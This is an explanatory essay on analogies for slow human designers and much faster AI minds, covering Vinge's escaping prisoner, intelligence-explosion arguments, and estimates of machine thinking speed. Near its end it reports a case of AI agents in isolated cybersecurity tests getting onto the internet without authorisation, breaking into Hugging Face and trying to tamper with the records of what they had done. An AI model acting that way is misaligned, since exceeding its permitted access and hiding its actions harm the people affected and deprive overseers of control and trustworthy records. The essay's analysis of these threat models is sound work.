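# Analogies for slow human designers building much faster minds

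## What do these analogies compare, and what would make one a good argument?

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in at home, with little access to outside data and with masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that such a prisoner would find a way out within a few years of thinking.

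Nobody has seen how humans would fare against a machine that outthinks them at everything, so people who argue about advanced AI often start from a case that is easier to picture. In these cases, a limited designer, owner or guard has made or holds a mind that is faster or better than the designer. The limited party may be a person, a company or a mindless process such as natural selection. The conclusion is about whether the designer can build such a mind, understand it or direct it. Directing it is the concern of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

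An analogy argues from a familiar case, which philosophers call the source, to a conclusion about another case, the target. Vinge's source is the prisoner, and his target is a confined superhuman computer, whose owners let it affect the world only through a narrow, watched channel. Vinge told the prisoner's story in answer to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could use such machines safely in this way.

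### Faster and better

A mind can differ from its designer in speed and in quality. The speed gap is how many times faster one mind thinks than the other. The quality gap is the difference in what the two minds can work out, however long they have.

Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity", and kept "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is more than just faster. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to one human insight. At the prisoner's ratio of a million, the dog would live those thousand years in under nine hours, but nobody would expect it to reason its way out of a locked house.

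In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named three kinds of superintelligence, and his names are still used. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot. The notes compare the three to a baker who bakes a cake faster, bakes more cakes, or bakes better ones. They also show why many minds are no substitute for one fast mind: a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching together find it only a little sooner than one would.

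The labels "speed superintelligence" and "quality superintelligence" partly overlap. The definition in EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* requires a system to be at least as fast as a typical human mind as well as much more intelligent, and Bostrom thought that any of the three forms (speed, collective and quality) could in time produce the others. Still, many arguments start with evidence for a speed gap and conclude that there is a quality gap, which that evidence does not support.

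A speed gap is easier to grasp as subjective time, which is time measured by the amount of thinking done. At a ratio of 1,000, one outside day holds 1,000 subjective days. Three other ratios give these figures:

| Speed gap | One second outside | One day outside | One year outside | Outside time for one subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 seconds | 50 days | 50 years | about a week |
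| 10,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | about 27 years | 10,000 years | about 53 minutes |
| 10 million | about 116 days | about 27,000 years | 10 million years | about 3 seconds |

The rows describe quite different situations. At a ratio of 50, a supervisor who takes the weekend off comes back to a hundred days of work, but can check in more often. At 10 million, a blink lasts more than a month for the faster mind, and no rota of supervisors will help. Vinge's ratio of a million falls between the lower two rows. His prisoner's "period of years" would take a few minutes of the masters' time, and the few weeks he expected such a mind to last before burning out would hold tens of thousands of subjective years.

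These figures come from multiplication alone, so they don't show what ratio any machine reaches or how much a mind can get done in the extra time while the outside world runs at its usual speed.

### When an analogy supports its conclusion

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* shows the basic form of an argument by analogy with an example: cigarettes may do more harm than good, and governments regulate them; AI is sufficiently similar to cigarettes in the relevant ways; so governments should regulate AI. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding which similarities are relevant.

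Counting similarities is not enough to show that an analogy is a good argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" between line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans gather.

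The philosopher of science Mary Hesse argued in 1966 that a good argument from analogy must meet two conditions. In the source, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature one wants to carry over, and nobody must have shown that the target lacks an essential part of that connection. The encyclopedia's entry treats this as slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and suggested that lightning would share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal. He knew of no cause that tied the thirteenth to the other twelve, but the correlation was strong, so it was reasonable for him to propose an experiment.

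Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows for Franklin's case and has two conditions. The source must show a clear connection, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the conclusion, and there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests by analogy that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. On Bartha's account, one tests this guess by listing what the proof about rectangles uses and checking whether boxes are known to lack any of it, so their extra dimension matters only if it makes the proof fail.

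The same test works on a speed gap. Suppose two equally good chess players play a game, one with fifty minutes on the clock and the other with one. The player with fifty minutes will usually win, because more time means more lines of play examined, and everything either player needs to know is on the board. The mapping is good if someone infers that a machine with a speed gap of 50 would find more loopholes in a contract in one afternoon than an equally able lawyer, since the contract also holds what the searcher needs and extra thinking turns into extra search. But the mapping fails if someone infers from the same game that the machine would bring a new drug to patients fifty times sooner. Much of the time in drug development is spent waiting to see what a compound does in people's bodies, and thinking faster does not shorten the wait.

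Whether an analogy is a good argument also depends on how much its conclusion claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies that make a conclusion probable to some degree from those that only make it worth investigating. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. The logician Susan Stebbing found this suggestive because Reid concluded so little. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. Like Reid's analogy, analogies about future AI can make it reasonable to investigate whether slow designers would lose control of a fast mind. Showing that the designers probably would requires knowing much more about future AI.

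Textbooks add that several analogies for one conclusion are stronger than one, but this is true only if the analogies are independent. Five stories that each take an enormous speed gap for granted are not independent, because they all rest on the same assumption.

### Intuition pumps

Some of these stories are better described as intuition pumps, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for thought experiments that draw out a particular intuition. Dennett coined the term in 1980 to criticize John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. Searle took this to show that running a program is not understanding. In Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996), Dennett explained that intuition pumps, including Plato's cave, are stories rather than arguments, and that they are fine when used carefully but open to abuse.

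Dennett tested thought experiments with a method he took from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, which was to vary each detail of the story, like turning the knobs on a machine, and see whether the intuition survived. According to *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, the two men found at least five knobs on the Chinese room, including one for how fast the being inside can work. If the intuition depends on details that shouldn't matter, those details are producing it. Dennett also held that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality. That is a reason to prefer a story with a speed ratio of 50 to the same story with a ratio of 10 million, if the conclusion survives the change.

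Vinge's prisoner analogy has at least two variables, the speed ratio and the prisoner's intelligence. If the prisoner thinks only 50 times faster than the masters, five years of plotting take about five weeks of the masters' time. Escape still looks possible, but the masters have time to notice something. If the ratio stays at a million but the prisoner is a dog, we no longer expect an escape. The analogy therefore depends on the prisoner's human intelligence at least as much as on the speed gap.

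Intuition pumps can persuade people. Critch (2022), in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, recommended showing people slow-motion footage before talking about AI risk. He had tried the underlying comparison on about 30 people, roughly half of whom also saw the video, and reported that the viewers spent considerably more time coming up with their own ideas of how things could go wrong. The trial was informal and measured engagement. One reader asked whether the video moved people towards an accurate estimate of the risk, objecting that a listener can become very engaged with a false picture.

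A story can fail as an analogy and still be a fair intuition pump. *That Alien Message The Animation* is a film of a 2008 story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a discussion of the film, one commenter accepted that the story is a poor analogy for AI risk but found it a semi-reasonable way to convey why vastly superhuman systems with the wrong goals would be dangerous.

### The case against AI analogies

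*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* refers its readers to Matthew Barnett, who made a general case against most AI risk analogies in 2024. He accepted analogies that explain a concor illustrate what someone has in mind, but objected that people then treat them as evidence. He allowed that an analogy can be evidence when its source belongs to a class of similar cases from which one can estimate how often something happens. But this requires collecting all the relevant cases, and people who write about AI risk tend to pick the ones that fit the mood they want. For example, they compare training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee that is charming at first but grows up and attacks its keeper. Barnett asked why they do not compare it to raising a golden retriever. Either comparison shows only that an outcome is possible, not that it is likely.

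Critics answered that nobody can reason about machines that do not yet exist without relying on something familiar, and that Barnett had done so too. He expected AIs to be born into human society and grow up among people, which is how people talk about children. Barnett replied that he had labelled that passage as a picture and based no argument on it.

Other critics thought he was objecting to the wrong thing. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and readers accept the comparison even though fields are not made of string. This fits the definition in *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), under which an analogy holds when two cases share the same system of relations, whether or not the things related are alike. A difference between AIs and chimpanzees can therefore refute an analogy between them only if it bears on the point at issue.

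The argument over the dog was the most useful part of the exchange. One critic pointed out that humans have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, each over a long time, so the golden retriever is a hand-picked example. Barnett answered that developers select AI systems for good behaviour during training, as breeders select dogs, whereas hardly anyone breeds chimpanzees for temperament. By then both sides had moved from swapping examples to arguing about what makes an animal tame and whether training does the same to a machine, which is the question Hesse and Bartha would have them ask.

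Today's language models resemble future AI far more than aliens or apes do, and one critic argued that this makes them the analogy most likely to cause overconfidence. Another critic suggested presenting every analogy alongside a plausible rival and explaining why the first fits better.

Barnett returned to the subject in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written with two co-founders of the AI company Mechanize. The paper attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the book draws an analogy to human evolution. In the chapter that makes the main argument,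 Barnett and colleagues counted about 800 words of dialogue between two fictional aliens and more than 1,400 words about a fictional company, and found effectively no empirical research.

Their reply also uses analogies, such as comparing moderately powerful AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut off but which could not easily take over the world either. Their better argument describes a mechanism. Natural selection acts only on genes, which don't store what an animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, adjusts every parameter of the network directly. Whether or not this difference settles the matter, it is a causal claim that others can check, and most of Barnett's 2024 objections don't apply to an analogy that comes with such a claim.

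### The main analogies by date

| Year | Author | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener, founder of cybernetics | A sorcerer's apprentice starts something that works too fast for him to stop in time | Speed |
| 1993 | Vinge | A prisoner thinks a million times faster than the masters outside | Speed |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | Humanity discovers that much slower beings are simulating its world | Speed and quality |
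| 2022 | Critch | Humans look nearly motionless to machines that run 10 million times faster | Speed |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | Natural selection, slow and without foresight, produces humans with aims of their own | Speed and quality |

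## Can designers build a mind that surpasses their own?

The stories of outwitted masters and guards are based on the assumption that a limited designer can make a mind faster or better than their own. People doubted this before anyone had built a computer. In her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, Ada Lovelace wrote that the machine could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

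By 1960 the objection had become a slogan: nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) observed that people also found this reassuring, because they reasoned that makers who had put in everything a machine holds could change its course at any time. Wiener rejected both the slogan and the reassurance. He argued that machines already "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this may make them dangerous as well as effective.

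His evidence came from checkers. He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, learning programs were markedly better than the people who had programmed them. He acknowledged that they were clumsy in the endgame, because they used one strategy throughout the game, and that at chess such programs were only fair amateurs.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal four months later. *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, from Today in Science History, reproduces passages in which Samuel insisted that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Barring malfunctions, he wrote, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel thought any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

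*Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports that Samuel's program was by then beating him consistently. Samuel accepted this but attributed it to the program's memory, accuracy and speed, not to a better quality of thought. The program could finish in seconds a plodding analysis that would take a person years. He also held that whoever makes a machine that seems smarter than people must understand more than the machine does.

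Both men were describing the same program, but they disagreed about what counts as putting something into it. Samuel had written every instruction, yet he could not have written down the skill the program used to beat him, because he did not have that skill himself.

### What the designer puts in

A designer of a learning program specifies a process and a way of scoring results. The skill comes from running the process. For a program like the ones Wiener described, it goes roughly like this:

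1. The designer writes the rules of the game into the program, so that it can list the legal moves in any position.
2. The program looks a few moves ahead. It cannot look to the end, since Burck put the number of possible choices in a game of checkers at 10<sup>40</sup>.
3. It gives each position it reaches a number, by adding up factors such as pieces and mobility, each multiplied by a weight.
4. It plays the move that leads to the best number, assuming that the opponent replies well.
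5. Between games it goes back over the record and looks for the weights that best separate the games it won from the games it lost. Then it plays on with those.

Suppose the program scores moves on only two factors, the lead in pieces, with a weight of 6, and the lead in available moves, with a weight of 1. A capture would leave it one piece ahead but three moves behind, which scores 6 − 3 = 3. A quiet move would leave it level on pieces and two moves ahead, which scores 2, so it captures. If the record of past games then lowers the weight of a piece to 4, the capture scores 1 and the quiet move still scores 2. The program now makes the quiet move, although nobody told it to and its programmer might think it a mistake.

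The program can overtake its programmer because recognising a win is much easier than producing one. Samuel could tell who had won a game even if he did not know how to win it himself.

The designers of a neural network supply even less. A network is a very large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters. The designers choose the form of the formula, the training examples, and a loss function, which measures how far an output is from the one they wanted. The parameters start random. The computer runs an example through the network, calculates the loss, works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Samuel picked the factors that his program weighed, but a network forms its own, and its designers often cannot say what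 they are.

Developers have a way to train a language model to surpass the people whose writing it learned to predict. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how recent progress in mathematics and coding relies on models that make their own attempts and learn from whether the attempts succeed. A proof checker or a test suite scores each attempt, so human examples don't set the standard. Similarly, a language model can propose programs while an automatic evaluator keeps the best. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) credits two such systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, with new mathematical constructions and new algorithms.

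This answers Lovelace's objection without contradicting her about the Analytical Engine. But as Wiener saw in 1960, a designer who specifies only the process can no longer follow many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

### Von Neumann's threshold and Good's explosion

Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over many generations, more complicated. This counters a more general version of the objection, that a maker must always be more complicated than what it makes. Machine tools seem to support that version. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann explained that it looks true because a machine that builds another needs a full description of the product, plus the equipment to read and follow it. He conjectured that there is a threshold of complexity below which machines can build only simpler machines and above which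 they can build machines as complicated as themselves or more so.

He supported this with a design for a machine with three parts: a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates the tape, and a controller that runs the two in turn. If the tape describes all three parts, the machine builds a copy of itself and gives the copy a duplicate of the tape. If the tape also describes an extra device, the offspring has that device even though its parent did not.

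So no law of logic prevents a machine from building a more complicated one. But von Neumann used "complexity" to mean something like the number and arrangement of parts, not intelligence, and he admitted this was vague. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a related question for AI: what formal capacity a system needs for its self-improvement to compound rather than degenerate. Von Neumann's design also doesn't specify who writes the improved tape.

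In a 1965 passage that Vinge quotes, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

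The first step is reasonable. If people have built the best machine they can, and it is a better designer than they are, it should find improvements they missed. Good's word "unquestionably" is much harder to defend. Stinson, in *Raising an AI Teenager*, points out that the argument is an induction, so it has to hold at every step. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 10% better and each later one gains half as much as the one before. The machine keeps improving forever but never gets more than about 21% better than it was at the start. If every redesign instead gains the full 10%, which Good's premises also allow, fifty of them make the machine 117 times as good.

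The economists and AI researchers Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turned the question into a condition that one could measure. Their basic model has two feedback loops. In one, the algorithms people already have make the next ones easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the search for algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when its input rises by 1%. If *a* is the strength of the first loop, and *b* and *c* are the two links of the second, progress accelerates without any more people or computers when

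*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1

With made-up values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.8, and the growth rate falls as the algorithms improve. If *c* is 1.4 instead, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, where only the first loop operates, economists have found values well below 1. Good's intelligence explosion therefore depends on how much AI adds to AI research, which he could not have known.

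### Chiang's case against self-improving machines

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". He also relied on analogies, which are worth testing in the same way as Vinge's.

Chiang asked why a person with an IQ of 300 should be able to turn other people with IQs of 300 into people with IQs of 350. A blog reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, objected that the question is persuasive largely because the step is so big. Going from 300 to 301 sounds easier, and fifty such steps reach 350. But that works only if the steps do not get harder, which is the point in dispute. The blog's better argument is that developers can give an AI system more computing power, whereas nobody can attach a second brain to their own. Developers also need not understand the resulting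 network for it to perform better.

Chiang also imagined an AI program as capable as an average programmer, running a hundred times faster for a year. He compared this to locking the programmer in a room for a hundred years with a single assignment. Like Vinge's dog, the analogy is a fair warning against inferring a quality gap from a speed gap. But the intuition that the programmer would fail depends heavily on the locked room and on there being only one programmer. Failure seems less certain if ten thousand programmers can run experiments and copy whatever works.

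His most technical comparison was with compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a processor can run. If a programmer writes a compiler that produces faster code and then uses it to compile itself, the new version runs faster than the old one. Compiling it again brings no further gain, because the compiler has become faster but no better at writing compilers. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) likewise holds that recursive self-improvement requires a system to become better at improving itself.

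The analogy does refute the idea of a program that grows ever smarter by reprocessing its own code, but hardly anyone now expects AI to improve that way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI agents, human researchers, automatic evaluators and data centres can together form a loop of improvement without any system rewriting itself.

Chiang believed that civilisations can recursively improve themselves. He argued that individuals do not make themselves much smarter, while societies build on earlier work, and that it took the combined populations of the United States and Europe to produce the Manhattan Project. The essay *Until Its Time Comes* largely agreed with him, but objected that nobody develops AI in isolation from civilisation.

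The point about numbers can also count against Chiang. Windows on Theory (2017), a blog on theoretical computer science, answered a similar argument by the AI researcher François Chollet by saying that simulating a larger, faster population of average people would speed up scientific discovery. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems match experts at AI research for about what today's systems cost to run, a single leading developer would have enough computing power for the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Progress would not rise in proportion, because the millions would duplicate some of each other's work and wait for the same computers to run experiments, but they would still resemble Chiang's civilisation more than his programmer in a locked room.

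### How much AI research AI now does

When Chiang wrote, there was little evidence either way. Now there is a good deal, most of it from AI companies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Code is only part of research, so a more informative figure is the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

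Anthropic also gives each new model the same AI research task, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold, so AI already surpasses the people who built it on this task.

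Judgement about what to try next has improved more slowly. Anthropic showed its models research sessions from just before a researcher took a wrong turn, and Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for an earlier model. The test included only moments when the researcher went wrong, so it doesn't show that the model has better judgement than researchers in general. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

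All this may not yet amount to a self-sustaining loop. In late 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued that no AI architecture had ever shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still put the loop below the threshold. By their rough calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the figure has been about 9%, and it has been rising.

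Chan and colleagues look further ahead, to a time when AI does all the research. From estimates of how fast the returns to research diminish, they conclude that progress could reach ten times today's rate in about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. Shortages of computing power for experiments could prevent this, though they call the evidence on that mixed.

Chiang was right that an intelligence explosion does not follow from the existence of a clever machine alone. The claim in his title, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", has held up less well. Computers now do a substantial part of the work of making better computers, alongside people, whereas most of his analogies concern a machine working alone.

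### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

If designers can build a mind superior to their own, how much can they know about what it will do? Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to imagine the near future had begun to feel "an opaque wall" across it. Yudkowsky later used chess to explain a more exact idea, which he named Vingean uncertainty.

If you could always predict a game-playing program's next move, you could play those moves yourself and be as strong as the program. A program stronger than you must therefore sometimes make moves you can't predict. You can still be nearly certain that it will beat you. You might give no single move more than a one-in-five chance of being played, yet be confident that the program will choose a good one.

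Chess ratings put numbers on this. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. The formula needs only the results of past games, not any knowledge of openings, tactics or moves, so a spectator who barely knows the rules can use it.

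Predicting the outcome of a chess game from the players' skill requires knowing their goals, which is easy to overlook because we assume both players are trying to win. If the stronger program were trying to prolong the game or to lose in an amusing way, you could predict very little about the result from its rating.

The two kinds of gap also limit a designer differently. If the machine is only faster, its designer could in principle retrace every step, given time. Wiener allowed that people may be able to understand any machine they make "sooner or later", but warned that this could come long after the machine had finished its task, perhaps generations later. If the gap is one of quality, the designer may be unable to follow the machine's steps even with extra time.

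The designer of a chess program still knows a lot about it. The designer knows that it will make only legal moves, and can measure its strength, predict the obvious recaptures, and study its games afterwards. But the designer doesn't know the program's particular plan before the program carries it out. This hardly matters in chess, where the worst a plan can do is lose the game. In other settings, an unforeseen plan may affect things that nobody thought to include in the score.

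### Making a superior mind and making it do what was meant

Wiener worried about a machine trained on war games to decide when to launch missiles. He wrote that if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. The machine would have surpassed its makers at the game they set it, but they would have chosen the wrong game. He therefore advised making sure that the purpose put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

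The process that builds a superior mind does not also ensure that the mind does what its designers intended. A learning process improves whatever its score rewards. In checkers, the score is winning, which is all the designers want. For most other work, designers have to use a score that only roughly matches what they want, and a more capable system may be better at finding where the two differ.

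Arguments on both sides confuse whether a machine can surpass its designers with whether it will obey them. People who repeated Lovelace's objection inferred from "it cannot surpass us" that "it will do as we say". Samuel's checkers program refuted the premise, but it does not prove that a machine that surpasses us will disobey, because the program's only goal was to win at checkers. Vinge's prisoner analogy makes the opposite mistake. It assumes a conflict of aims from the start, since a person locked up at home wants to get out regardless of how fast he thinks. In his comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) credited computers with a million-fold speed advantage over the brain, the same ratio that Vinge would give his prisoner twelve years later. Samuel still thought Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He differed from Vinge over whether the machine would have purposes of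 its own.

Samuel's side of that disagreement has become harder to defend. He wrote that a machine will do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. Chan and colleagues describe a case from 2026 in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Nobody had instructed them to do this. They needed only enough skill to find a route that their makers had neither intended nor ruled out, not a will in Samuel's sense or a general superiority to their makers.

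Good recognized the second difficulty but mentioned it only briefly. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it "is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

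## How many times faster than a person could a machine think?

People's ability to follow or correct a superior machine depends partly on how much faster it thinks than they do. Published estimates range from about 5 times to 10 million times human speed. Most of the spread comes from whether people count processor clock ticks, steps inside a neural network, words, or finished tasks.

### Where 10 million and 10,000 come from

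Critch's figure comes from dividing two frequencies. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, he wrote that transistors can fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells. When a reader asked for a source, another worked out the likely sum. A processor's clock, the signal that keeps its circuits in step, ticks about a billion times a second (1 gigahertz). A neuron can fire about 100 times a second (100 hertz). So

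1,000,000,000 / 100 = 10,000,000

The ratio depends on the assumed firing rate of 100 hertz. Another commenter put the fastest neurons at about 1,000 hertz and the median neuron at about 1 hertz, which would put the ratio anywhere from a million to a billion. For a few tasks, such as locating a sound, the timing of a spike matters to within several microseconds. If all thought worked on that timescale, the ratio would drop to a few thousand.

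Yudkowsky and Soares use a more cautious version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They allow 1,000 transistor operations for the work of one neural spike. A billion operations a second would then do the work of a million spikes a second, 10,000 times the rate of a fast neuron. They conclude that even modern hardware could run human-quality thought 10,000 times faster than a person thinks.

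Both calculations compare single steps, but a thought takes many steps, and a machine may need more or fewer of them than a brain does. What we want to know is

speed gap = (machine steps per second / brain steps per second) × (steps the brain needs / steps the machine needs)

counting only steps that have to happen one after another. If a machine's steps come 10,000 times faster but it needs 100 times as many to reach the same conclusion, it thinks 100 times faster. The popular figures leave out the second bracket, which amounts to assuming that it equals 1.

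### Erdil's objection

Ege Erdil, one of Barnett's co-authors on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attacked the clock-speed argument in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). His complaint was that a processor does nothing useful in one tick. He showed this with the A100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2020 and that is now old:

1. The chip's clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching a number from its nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350.
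2. Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication, which combines the numbers entering a layer with that layer's parameters. Even the smallest one takes about 4.5 microseconds. One that makes efficient use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds.
3. A large language model has around 100 layers, and each needs at least two multiplications in sequence, so there are about 200 in a row.
4. 200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds. In that time the model produces one token, the unit of text, about three quarters of an English word, that a language model reads or writes in one step.
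5. The model therefore writes 50 tokens a second.

By these figures, a single token takes about 28 million ticks. If we count each matrix multiplication as a step, the model takes 10,000 steps a second, which is only 100 times the firing rate of a fast neuron.

Erdil first concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which current models think faster than people. When questioned, he weakened this claim, saying that AIs can think faster than humans, but not 10 million times faster, and that clock speed is not the reason.

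Erdil's 50 tokens a second also depends on using the chips economically. In *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022), the statistician Jacob Steinhardt estimated how fast A100s could run if operators split every multiplication across hundreds of them. Each multiplication would take 4 to 5 microseconds, and a token, which requires 160 in a row, would take about 0.7 milliseconds. That is about 1,400 tokens a second, 28 times Erdil's figure, on the same type of chip.

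Nobody serves models that way, and Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, explained why. When several chips share a multiplication they have to combine their results before the next one can start. In his model there are four such exchanges in each layer. Each costs at least 6.8 microseconds, plus about 4 more to launch the calculation. For a network with 80 layers this comes to

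80 × 4 × 10.8 microseconds ≈ 3.5 milliseconds

so the network could not get past about 290 tokens a second even if the arithmetic took no time at all. Adding chips shortens the arithmetic but lengthens the exchanges, and past a certain number it makes the model slower. With cost no object, Erdil's model gives top speeds between 106 and 215 tokens a second for five well-known language models on the H100, the A100's successor. Those figures already include a trick called speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once.

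Better chips of the same kind increase a model's speed only modestly. According to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, speed rises roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, and falls with the square root of the number of parameters. Chips with eight times the bandwidth would only double a model's speed, and quadrupling the number of parameters would cancel that gain. Erdil found that, at a fixed cost per token, each new generation of Nvidia chips increased speed by about 25%. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about ten generations.

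### Could different hardware do much better?

All of this concerns general-purpose AI chips, but an engineer who works on them replied to Erdil's post that chips could be built differently. By his estimate, an H100 has about 560,000 multiplying circuits, so running a network with 175 billion parameters means using each circuit about 310,000 times per pass. A machine with one circuit for every parameter would avoid this reuse, but it would need the silicon of about 310,000 H100s. The engineer thought it would run 1 to 2 million times faster than the brain, which he assumed completes one or two thousand steps a second.

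Erdil replied that the speed of light would limit the machine's clock speed. He argued that a single chip with a million billion multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and since light takes over 3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, the clock could tick at most about 300,000 times a second. The engineer said that designers would use some 10,000 separate chips with optical links, so that no signal had to cross the whole machine in one tick. Known physics therefore seems to permit a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person, but the engineer conceded that it would make little commercial sense, because the same silicon would earn more running many slower copies.

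Signals also travel much faster in wires than in nerves. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres a second, while wires carry them at more than half the speed of light. In the 1.5 milliseconds a fast nerve signal takes to cross 15 centimetres of brain, a signal in a wire can travel more than 200 kilometres, so distance alone would not hold back a machine the size of a building. In 10 microseconds a signal could travel more than a kilometre of wire, and the chips are usually a few metres apart, so Erdil's delays come mostly from starting up operations and coordinating the exchange. Engineers can reduce these delays but have not eliminated them.

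In a third reply, one of Erdil's critics estimated that a desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts of heat per cubic centimetre, 100,000 times the brain's roughly 0.01. On this view, evolution had to build a brain that uses very little energy, and did so by making it slow and highly parallel. Silicon has no such restriction, so anyone who learns to run the brain's computations on it could run them at far higher power, which usually makes them faster.

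The argument does show that biology is a poor guide to how fast thought can go, but it is a weak measure of the speed gap because some of the extra power is wasted. Erdil estimated that the brain does about as much computation on 20 watts as an H100 chip does on 700. If silicon needs 35 times the energy for the same work, the ratio of 100,000 falls to about 3,000. This is a ratio of computation per cubic centimetre, and it is a separate question how much of it a designer could turn into serial speed, the rate at which a system completes steps that each depend on the one before.

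### The argument over the book's 10,000

The passage on transistors and neurons in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) revived the same dispute. One critic called the passage an egregious error, and another called its claim "utterly false".

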